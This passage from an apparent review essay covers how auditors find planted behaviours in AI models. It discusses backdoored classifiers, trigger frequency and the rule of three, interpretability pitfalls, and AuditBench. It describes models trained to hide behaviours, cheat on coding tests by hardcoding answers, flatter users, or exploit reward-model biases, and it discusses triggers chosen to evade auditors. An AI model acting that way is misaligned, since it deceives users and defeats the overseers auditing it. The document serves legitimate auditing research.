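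The judge also has to decide how much of a text must match. Almost any short sentence is online somewhere, so an internet-only rule barely restricts short prompts. "What is the capital of Peru?" passes even if the auditor has just typed it, because the rule only requires that the words exist online.

For longer texts, the judge could borrow a test that Xu and colleagues used to see whether benchmark questions had leaked onto the web. They took every 50-character passage of a question, moving along one word at a time, and calculated

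overlap = passages found in the corpus ÷ passages checked.

They called a question "clean" below 20 per cent, "suspicious" from 20 to 80 per cent, and "dirty" at 80 per cent or more. A judge enforcing an internet-only rule would accept the dirty texts and reject the clean ones.

This test is far too lenient with edits to long texts. If the auditor changes one word in a 2,000-character web page, only about nine of the roughly 325 passages the test checks include that word (at about six characters a word), so the overlap is still 97 per cent. The score is much the same if the auditor joins the first half of one page to the second half of another, although nobody has ever written the resulting text. But in a 100-character prompt with the changed word in the middle, every passage includes that word, and the overlap falls to around zero unless the new wording is also online.

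A judge who requires a complete match avoids this problem but will reject genuine web text over a stray space or a curly quotation mark. A search that tolerates small differences would help. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes one that covers 1.4 trillion tokens and usually answers in under 0.3 seconds. It represents words as vectors to measure how similar they are, and it allows for added or missing words. To search for "olympics gold medal", it lists terms similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of these with terms similar to "gold", drops the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding candidates at every step keeps their number manageable.

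On the measure used by Yoneda and colleagues, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, where identical phrases score 1. A judge therefore shouldn't accept a text just because something similar is online, since the differing word may be the point of the prompt. Searching for both exact and near matches helps the judge spot edited text. If a long prompt has a near match but no exact one, the auditor has probably edited a web page, and the judge can ask what changed.

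### Cut-off dates and leaked training data

Without a cut-off date, an auditor could get round the internet-only rule by posting a prompt on a blog and then using it. The judge therefore has to know when a text went online. According to the Pew Research Center, only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code. The crawl date is more useful, because a page in a January 2025 snapshot must have been online by then, whatever date it carries.

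The cut-off should come before the attacker starts work, not just before the auditor does, because researchers often publish the data they used to plant a behaviour. Marks and colleagues planted the hidden objective in their auditing game partly by training the model on made-up documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The trained model tried to exploit these biases, for example by recommending films when nobody had asked for any. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with the documents. *AuditBench* also released its training data.

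Publishing the data lets other researchers check and reuse the work. But Hubinger's auditor must never see the attacker's training data, and an internet-only rule without a suitable cut-off would allow these documents as inputs. An auditor who noticed the unwanted film recommendations could search for an explanation and find it in them. If the auditor is a language model, it may have read the documents during its own training, and restricting its inputs afterwards would not undo that.

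A tool can also reveal the answer if it was trained on the planted data. In the original game, the interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, so some of its features could reflect them. The replication used a standard sparse autoencoder, trained on ordinary chat conversations. The researchers still found a feature that was active where the model exploited the supposed biases, but they didn't run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that auditors using their tool could succeed when they had no access to the planted training data and the tool had not been trained on it. A judge who restricts the auditor's inputs should therefore apply the same restriction to the data used to build the tools.

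### Web text written by AI

A judge who has confirmed that a page was online before the cut-off still doesn't know whether a person wrote it. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied English-language websites saved by the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written all or part of about 35 per cent of newly published sites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found 35 per cent, for pages in a July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

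Both teams used detectors from Pangram, which may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Pages with dates are also not a random sample of the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure for articles and list-style posts, from an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite in which AI was the main author of around half of new ones since early 2025. "At least a third" seems a reasonable estimate for new English-language pages.

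The share of all pages is lower, since many are old. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24 per cent of pages in all languages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. Its sample was much larger, at 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, and it corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by measuring how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text to find. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of flagged pages without such a correction, and it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

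Web pages containing AI text still count as natural data, because their owners didn't make them for an audit. But the AI text matters if a judge chose an internet-only rule believing that the auditor would then be using human writing. Running a detector on each input wouldn't solve this, because detectors misjudge individual texts. The judge could instead choose a source with less AI text. In samples that Bestvater and colleagues took in the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9 per cent of .com pages and about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated 11.6 per cent for the most widely linked sites and 27.5 per cent for the least. Allowing only pages from before November 2022 would remove nearly all the AI text, but the auditor would then have no natural data about anything more recent.

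## What natural data can and cannot reveal

An auditor who is allowed to run the target model only on natural data can set off the planted behaviour only if that data contains its trigger. The chance of this depends on how common the trigger is and how much text the auditor runs the model on.

### How much text it takes

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction p of the documents in some source, and the auditor runs the model on n of these documents, drawn at random. Each document lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

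chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one document in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who samples 100,000 documents has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that contains it. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a million documents and 95 per cent with three million.

An attacker can make p very small by combining conditions. For example, the recipe model doubles the salt only when someone asks in Portuguese for a lentil dish for exactly eleven people. Suppose that 2 per cent of recipe requests are in Portuguese, 1 per cent involve lentils, and one in a thousand mentions eleven guests. If these features are independent, one request in five million has all three, and the auditor needs 15 million requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the trigger is a password that the attacker has just made up, p is zero and no amount of natural text will trigger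 the behaviour.

The formula also assumes independent draws, which are hard to get from the web. Ten thousand copies of the same page provide little more evidence than one. Triggers also cluster, so an auditor who reads straight through one part of a crawl could miss a single forum, on Brazilian cookery for example, that contains nearly all of them.

The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose n documents produce no hit. The trigger frequency p at which this result would have had only a 5 per cent chance is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n documents without a hit, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/n of the documents in that source contain the trigger. For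 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Three million clean documents therefore put the trigger's frequency below one in a million. That may not be very reassuring, since a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations could still misbehave 100 times a day. The limit also applies only to the source the auditor sampled, so the auditor learns little from a clean run on Wikipedia about how often people type the trigger into a chat window.

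Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the sample. This is reasonable if users enter the trigger by accident, but it fails if somebody knows the trigger and enters it on purpose, because its frequency in old text then doesn't matter.

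The auditor must also recognise the behaviour when it appears. If they do so with probability d each time, p × d replaces p in the formula. When a trigger occurs in one document per million and the auditor notices the behaviour one time in ten, a search of three million documents has only a 26 per cent chance of detecting it. A search that finds nothing therefore puts an upper limit on p × d, so a common trigger can go undetected in a very large search if the behaviour is easy to overlook.

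Some behaviours are hard to recognise in any single output. For example, one political remark from a chatbot doesn't show that it has a slant. The auditor can use a more sensitive check, but it will produce more false alarms. A program that wrongly flags one ordinary output in a thousand would flag about 3,000 of the three million outputs, along with perhaps three real hits, and someone would have to sort through them.

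These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they rest on the assumption that a document without the trigger is uninformative. Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text.

### Records of real use

Natural data can contain triggers that the auditor would never think of. Someone writing test prompts for the recipe model would probably not try eleven guests, but someone planning a family dinner may well have. Data from the model's own users also show how it behaves in the situations people actually put it in. If a behaviour does not appear in a large random sample of such data, it is rare in ordinary use, though it may still be serious.

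Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, defends this kind of evidence in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe. She replies to Casper and colleagues, who list five limitations of black-box access, and rejects all five as objections to her work.

The first objection is that black-box auditors have to choose inputs by rules of thumb, which won't give them a general understanding of the system. O'Neil answers that she uses all the historical data she can get, not rules of thumb or synthetic inputs, and looks at "how actual people were actually treated". She considers this more thorough, and she doesn't think an audit needs to produce understanding, which she calls an unattainable goal.

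Casper and colleagues also complain that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately and can offer little help with repairs. O'Neil agrees, but says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. Finding the cause is a job for engineers, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems that can be fixed. She also accepts that black-box methods are unreliable for explaining individual decisions, because she thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense.

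The sharpest disagreement is over a system that passes statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Casper and colleagues think this shows that black-box results can mislead. O'Neil wouldn't mind the reasoning as long as the system passed consistently, preferably on a battery of tests.

What natural data can reveal depends largely on the kind of system and the kind of fault. O'Neil mentions an algorithm that treated black patients badly. A fault like that affects a large group, so p is large and ordinary records will contain many cases. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw, but developers can't change how the system treated last year's patients. An auditor with complete records therefore has good reason to prefer them to a fresh test in this case.

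But the failures that most worry Casper and colleagues include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors, which respond to a trigger. People construct these prompts and triggers deliberately, and the records may not contain any of them. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for faults of this kind, because using all the historical data doesn't help much if the trigger has never come up.

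O'Neil's method also needs more than query access. The companies she audits provide the records she uses, sometimes because a regulator requires it, and Casper and colleagues would probably count such records as a kind of outside-the-box access. An auditing game has no such records because the attacker has only just made the target model. Replaying old users' messages to the model gives the auditor natural inputs but no history of what the model did to anyone.

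If real records are unavailable, a company might offer synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, an Oxford Internet Institute project, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of decision-making algorithms, such as one that advises on parole. They varied the data auditors received to see whether the auditors could measure disparities in how an algorithm treats different groups. Auditors given synthetic data tended to underestimate the disparities. The researchers' explanation is that such data can miss the finer patterns of social inequality.

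Auditors were also more likely to underestimate a disparity when they used real data with incomplete records, and Zaccour and colleagues conclude that people should take a disparity seriously even if it turns up in imperfect data. Auditors could measure fairness accurately from aggregate statistics with a little random noise added to protect privacy, but they couldn't use those statistics to investigate why a disparity existed.

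This is a good argument against using generated records in place of real ones. A generator that loses subtle differences between groups would probably lose a rare trigger too. The argument doesn't apply to inputs that an auditor writes to test a particular suspicion, such as two parole applications that differ only in the applicant's race. Those are not meant to resemble the population, and an auditor would be unlikely to find such a pair among real applications.

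### One neuron, several meanings

Many transparency tools depend on natural data for their explanations. To find out what a unit in a network responds to, researchers often run the model on a large corpus, record the unit's activation on each passage and read the ten or so passages where it was highest. If those passages are all about football, they label it a football unit. The unit might respond even more strongly to something that isn't in the corpus, but the researchers couldn't learn that from these passages.

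*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that labelling a neuron from its top examples in one dataset can be badly misleading. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In online novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. The model was the same each time, and each set of examples would have supported a confident label.

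To see how common this was, the researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top examples for a neuron and others contained random sentences, and the annotators did not know which were which. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random ones. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

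The study also included sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of these sets. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role, since a random mixture is just as likely to produce such a theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, and BERT's vectors for the four datasets lie in largely separate regions, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten often resemble one another whether or not the neuron represents what they have in common. People are also quick to see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found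 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some of the structure was real. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Fewer than 2 per cent did so in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

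### Photographs against synthesised images

Feature visualisation uses images created by an optimiser instead of images from a corpus. Its supporters expected these to show more precisely than photographs what a unit responds to. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with its face, so photographs alone may not show which of the two activates the unit, but an optimiser can produce eyes without a face.

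Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what activates a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images as examples and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

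A second experiment with 23 participants gave a similar result, and experience with such networks made no significant difference. Photographs still did better when participants saw only one example, at 73 per cent against about 64 per cent.

The test favored photographs in one way, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is fair for most users of image classifiers, but an auditor may be looking for a trigger that no photograph contains.

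Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task in which the supposed precision of synthesised images was more likely to help. They made two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked 323 people recruited online which copy would activate the unit more. To answer, participants had to know which part of the picture mattered. Neither synthesised images nor photographs helped much. Participants who saw synthesised examples were right 67 per cent of the time, and those who saw photographs or other kinds of example were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. Those who saw no examples were still right 60 per cent of the time, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent.

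Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image models, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were again more helpful than synthesised images, this time for every model, with scores of around 80 per cent. These scores fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder.

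None of the participants was looking for a planted behaviour, and the strongest natural examples are poorly suited to finding one. In Olah's game, the altered network classifies a dog beside a cat as a rifle. An auditor who looks up the nine photographs that most strongly activate the network's "rifle" output will probably see nine rifles, even if the collection contains thousands of dogs with cats. A larger collection wouldn't help, because it would also contain more rifles. The auditor would do better to sample photographs from the whole range of activations, including moderately high ones.

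### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of corpus

Most recent work on this problem concerns the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model describe each feature from its activating examples and another score the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores depend on the corpus, using 10,000 short passages from each of four sources: the Pile (a mixed collection similar to the autoencoders' training data), the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They studied autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

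Average scores hardly changed between corpora, but the scores of individual features varied widely. In the detection test, a language model uses a feature's description to pick out the passages that activate the feature, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. The researchers measured the consistency of individual features' scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. They treat correlations below 0.5 as poor. The correlation for detection was 0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus, and for their three other tests it was between about 0.02 and 0.16. The ten best-scoring features on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would.

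Some of this instability may reflect real differences between sources, as van der Ben and colleagues point out. For example, a feature that responds to computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But they found the same instability between the Pile and C4, both general collections, and even between random samples from one corpus. An auditor who gets a different result from a second source should therefore draw another sample from the first before attributing the difference to the source.

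The corpus also determines which features researchers can describe at all. Of 300 features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled for Pythia, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, but only 215 on Wikipedia. A feature may look useless when the corpus just lacks text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a supposedly dead feature whose effect on the model's output was associated with words that suggested gaming and game mechanics. The researchers used this description to activate the feature.

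That is only one feature, but it suggests how an auditor could miss a planted behaviour. If a feature responded only to the trigger, and the trigger never occurred in the auditor's corpus, the feature would look dead and the auditor would probably skip it. An autoencoder trained on data without the trigger might not have such a feature at all.

Researchers could train autoencoders on different corpora and compare their features, but they would need to allow for differences that arise by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting values between training runs. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. If a feature appears in only one of two autoencoders trained on different corpora, the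 difference in corpora may therefore not be the cause.

Researchers can also describe features without a corpus. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared two ways of starting a description for 100 features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One used activating examples that other researchers had collected from a corpus. The other ran the model on tokens from its vocabulary one at a time, with almost no surrounding text. An automated agent then tested and revised each description. Descriptions scored well when prompts that matched them activated the feature and near misses did not.

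The corpus examples gave better first descriptions than the single tokens, scoring 82.1 per cent against 72.7. After revision, the scores were 91.4 and 88.5. The corpus examples kept this small lead even though a language model wrote the test prompts. The single tokens came close without a corpus search, which makes them useful to an auditor who cares about only a few features. They seem less suitable as a starting point for features that respond to a whole phrase or situation.

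Both approaches look for what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats but makes the model more likely to produce words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features for which they had reliable descriptions of both activation and effect, the two descriptions differed in meaning in 70.7 per cent of cases. An auditor who found the cat feature through its strongest natural examples would have to alter its activation, or at least examine its effect on the output, to learn that it makes affectionate words more likely.

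## What synthetic inputs can and cannot reveal

An auditor who can make new inputs doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear in existing text. One of the two main methods is to use an optimiser, which builds an input in small steps and uses the audited model's internals to check whether each change brings it closer to some goal. This requires gradients and a goal that a computer can calculate. The other is to have a language model write prompts, much as a person would, but a hundred at a time. This requires neither gradients nor a calculable goal, but someone usually has to suggest what the model should write about.

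### Growing a trigger from noise

Optimisation is easier with images than with text, because an optimiser can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token. Much of the research therefore concerns image classifiers with backdoors, also called trojans. In a typical attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them the same wrong label. The trained network then gives that label to almost any image with the mark, and classifies other images normally.

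Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, describe a detector that can find a trojan without any real images. It starts with an image of random noise, x, and looks for a change that makes neurons near the end of the network respond as strongly as possible. The change has two parts: a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern δ, which supplies the new colours. The altered image is

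x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ.

A pixel stays as it was where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. Over 5,000 steps, the optimiser adjusts the mask and the pattern to maximise

Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) − λ Σ mⱼ.

Here rᵢ is the response of neuron i. The optimiser also adjusts the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, so that it can give more weight to the neurons that matter most. The last term penalises altering a large part of the image, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

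The detector then compares the network's scores for the original and altered images. It repeats this for many starting images and averages the rise in score for each class. If one class rises far more than the others, the detector reports a trojan and identifies that class as the wrong label the trojan produces.

The method relies on a shortcut that the attack creates in the network. A small mark is enough to override everything else in the picture, so an optimiser searching for changes that excite the neurons tends to find something like the mark. In a clean network, the changes it finds look like random noise. The method works without advance information about what the trigger looks like or which label it produces.

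Wang and colleagues tested the detector on ten networks with trojans and ten without. Starting from noise, it reached an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trojan scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For trojans whose trigger worked only 30 per cent of the time, the AUROC fell to 0.70.

A second detector, which uses a few clean images of each class, scored 0.82 on these unreliable trojans. It looks for one change that makes the network misclassify images from all the other classes, and for separate changes that make the network assign each image to the suspected class. If both kinds of change affect the neurons in nearly the same way, they probably use the same shortcut. In a larger test, this detector correctly identified 82 of 85 networks with trojans and 84 of 85 clean ones. Neural Cleanse, an earlier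 method that also needs clean images, correctly identified 48 and 54.

Wang and colleagues call the first detector data-free, but it still needs synthetic inputs, so, like feature visualisation, it wouldn't work if those were banned. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later data-free detector for people who run model-sharing platforms and receive networks without any data. The paper reports that this detector finds complex backdoors that earlier data-free methods could not, and that it outperforms some methods that use clean samples.

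An auditor in Hubinger's game would need more than a trojan detector's output, because the judge scores a description. A detector can show that a network has a trojan and which label the trojan produces, and the pattern it recovers may reveal the trigger's shape. But Wang and colleagues found that the recovered pattern could differ from the real trigger in colour and position.

### Whether people can recognise the trigger

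Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthetic images help people work out what a trigger is. They argue that a tool that explains how a network handles a set of images can describe only the features those images contain, so it can't find a trigger that isn't among them. If the trigger is among them, looking at how the network classified the images may work just as well. They therefore favour feature synthesis methods, such as feature visualisation, which construct inputs from scratch to produce a chosen response.

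For the test, they planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Type (four of each) | Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes anything a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes anything ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes anything a cicada | 31–43% |

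Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. A green star, for example, made the model classify wallets as orangutans but had no such effect on other objects.

The researchers first tried 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. They ran the tools on images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the marked areas matched the trigger's position. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the answer changes, beat it consistently. Occlusion needs only the network's outputs, so the best of the 16 tools was a form of ordinary testing with synthetic inputs.

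They then tested seven existing synthesis tools. Four were versions of feature visualisation, one (TABOR) is designed to reconstruct a trojan's trigger, and two optimise patches that fool the network. They added two tools of their own, both based on the patch method that did best. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and 100 people saw the ten that best met the optimiser's goal. Participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

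No single tool let people choose correctly more than half the time on average. TABOR did poorly, although the researchers had reproduced its earlier success with small triggers. Images of what excited the "bullfrog" output were more useful than images of what excited the internal neurons that contributed most to it. People did slightly better with images from all nine tools at once, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for the style trojans.

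Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools while starting with less. That seems plausible, but the two kinds of tool were given different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. The researchers also gave the synthesis tools information that an auditor would lack, namely which label each trojan produced and, where it mattered, which class of image to start from. An auditor would have 1,000 possible labels to consider and no list of eight options to choose from. But an auditor could check a guess, for example by pasting a strawberry into a picture of a wolf, which the participants couldn't do.

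The natural-feature trojans are a poor illustration of the argument about datasets, because ordinary photographs contain their triggers. The researchers relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each of these trojans. If forks are just as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 show a fork, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. An auditor could find them without any tool by looking through the photographs the network mislabels as cicadas.

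### Prompts by the hundred

*AuditBench* is the fullest test of synthetic inputs on language models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. They trained four models for each behaviour, by different methods, and trained all of them not to admit to it.

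The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per condition.

The best tool was a form of text completion. An ordinary chatbot prompt marks the user's words as a message to answer. Text completion leaves out these markers, so the model simply continues a piece of text, and it may reveal things that it has learned to hide as an assistant. The tool works in four steps:

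1. The agent chooses a batch of 20 or 100 prompts and can add a hint about what to explore.
2. A second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the prompts. These might be the start of a memo, a diary entry, a log file or a sentence about the writer's real beliefs.
3. The target continues each one for up to 128 tokens.
4. The agent receives all the prompts and continuations, and can follow up in chat or ask for another batch.

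Two other tools used a helper in the same way. With prefilling, the helper also writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
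| Text completion with a helper | 58.0 |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The white-box tools did worse than the three tools with helpers. On the quarter of the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 for plain chat. On the half trained more effectively against confessing, they were nearly four points worse than plain chat. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the better white-box tools. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

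### The gap between evidence and answer

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They could detect it because they had also scored the tools without an agent. In one of these tests, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output would have pointed a blind auditor towards it.

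One of the three explanations given for the gap is that agents neglected useful tools. When text completion came without a helper, the agent did not use it at all in two thirds of its audits. Agents with prefilling often started the target's response with words it would probably have produced anyway.

Tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries of 50 conversations asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with plain chat. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

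The third explanation is that it's easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to think of the answer. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. It also failed to infer the answer from black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a target growing more enthusiastic during conversations, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent took this for an attempt to please the user.

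A low score in *AuditBench* may mean that the tool found nothing, or that Claude Haiku 4.5 made poor use of what the tool found. A more capable agent might make better use of the findings, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper and procedure to matter less as agents improve.

### Better tools or better inputs

The tools also received very different inputs, so the table's ranking partly reflects the inputs. Text completion shows this most clearly because it appears both with and without a helper. The helper raised success by about 23 points, even though the target and the kind of access were the same and the agent could in principle have written the same prompts itself.

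Some of this gain comes from how the benchmark counted effort. An audit ended when the agent had generated 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. Prompts that the agent wrote itself counted towards this limit, but an agent with a helper could get 100 prompts and continuations by writing only a short hint.

The agent couldn't choose prompts for the sparse autoencoder, logit lens or activation oracles, or give these tools a hint. Their 50 fixed prompts asked the target about itself, as in "What question are you hoping I never ask?" None of these tools could show how the target processed a question about Russian foreign policy, because none of the prompts contained one. The researchers also chose the filters for the sparse autoencoder and logit lens by testing them on a single prompt, "What is your goal?"

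Limited inputs can't fully explain the tools' scores. Both steering tools worked on any prompt the agent chose, yet one of them, steering towards honesty, had the lowest score in the table. The activation oracles read the same 50 prompts as the sparse autoencoder and did better. This is the benchmark's closest approach to ranking white-box tools on equal terms, although the two tools read different layers and the researchers filtered their output differently.

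Even a fixed prompt can sometimes point to a topic it doesn't mention. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with plain chat, in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracles. This counts against a strict version of the claim that tools can describe only what is in the data. But text completion and prefilling, the tools with helpers, did at least as well, with 15 successes each.

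Prompts written by a language model may also be especially good at triggering the planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude models to write the scenarios and documents for training the targets, and then checked each target on scenarios also written by a Claude model. Every target therefore misbehaves on at least some model-written prompts. A helper from the Claude family probably writes similar prompts, and it might find a behaviour planted by other means harder to detect.

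To separate the effect of the tools from that of the inputs, researchers could give the sparse autoencoder the helper's prompts, with the same hints and the same number of prompts. If the white-box tools then added nothing, that would be good evidence against them, at least with this agent. None of the benchmark's 13 conditions makes this comparison, so the benchmark can show a developer which complete package finds most, but it provides much less evidence about whether reading activations helps. With equal inputs, gradient methods had a modest advantage in *Pando*, but *AuditBench* didn't test those methods.

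### Thinking of the right topic

Prompts from a helper cover only the topics that someone has thought of. If the auditor of the recipe model asks for 100 varied recipe requests, the helper will almost certainly not write one in Portuguese for a lentil dish for exactly eleven people. If the auditor adds a hint to include requests in Portuguese for lentil dishes for groups of different sizes, one of the 100 may well be for eleven. The hint could raise the trigger's frequency from one in five million, its fixed rate in the natural data, to perhaps one in 20, but only an auditor who had nearly guessed the answer would give that hint.

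What Petri helps an auditor find depends heavily on its list of topics. The version in *AuditBench* used 106 standard starting instructions, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. The agent using Petri's transcripts identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using plain chat. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 using plain chat.

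The auditor can also let the target supply the topic. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditing agent rarely found this through plain chat, and the white-box tools didn't help. When the agent had the target write user messages in bulk, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

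This works only if training has made the target more likely to write about its trigger. An attacker who knows the auditor's methods could try to prevent that. If the trigger is a random password, neither the helper nor the auditor is likely to produce it by chance.

Optimisation avoids the problem of topics when the possible outputs form a short list, as with an image classifier, where a detector can try every label in turn. An auditor of a language model would first have to specify a target output, which may be what they are trying to discover.

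### Failures that no user would meet

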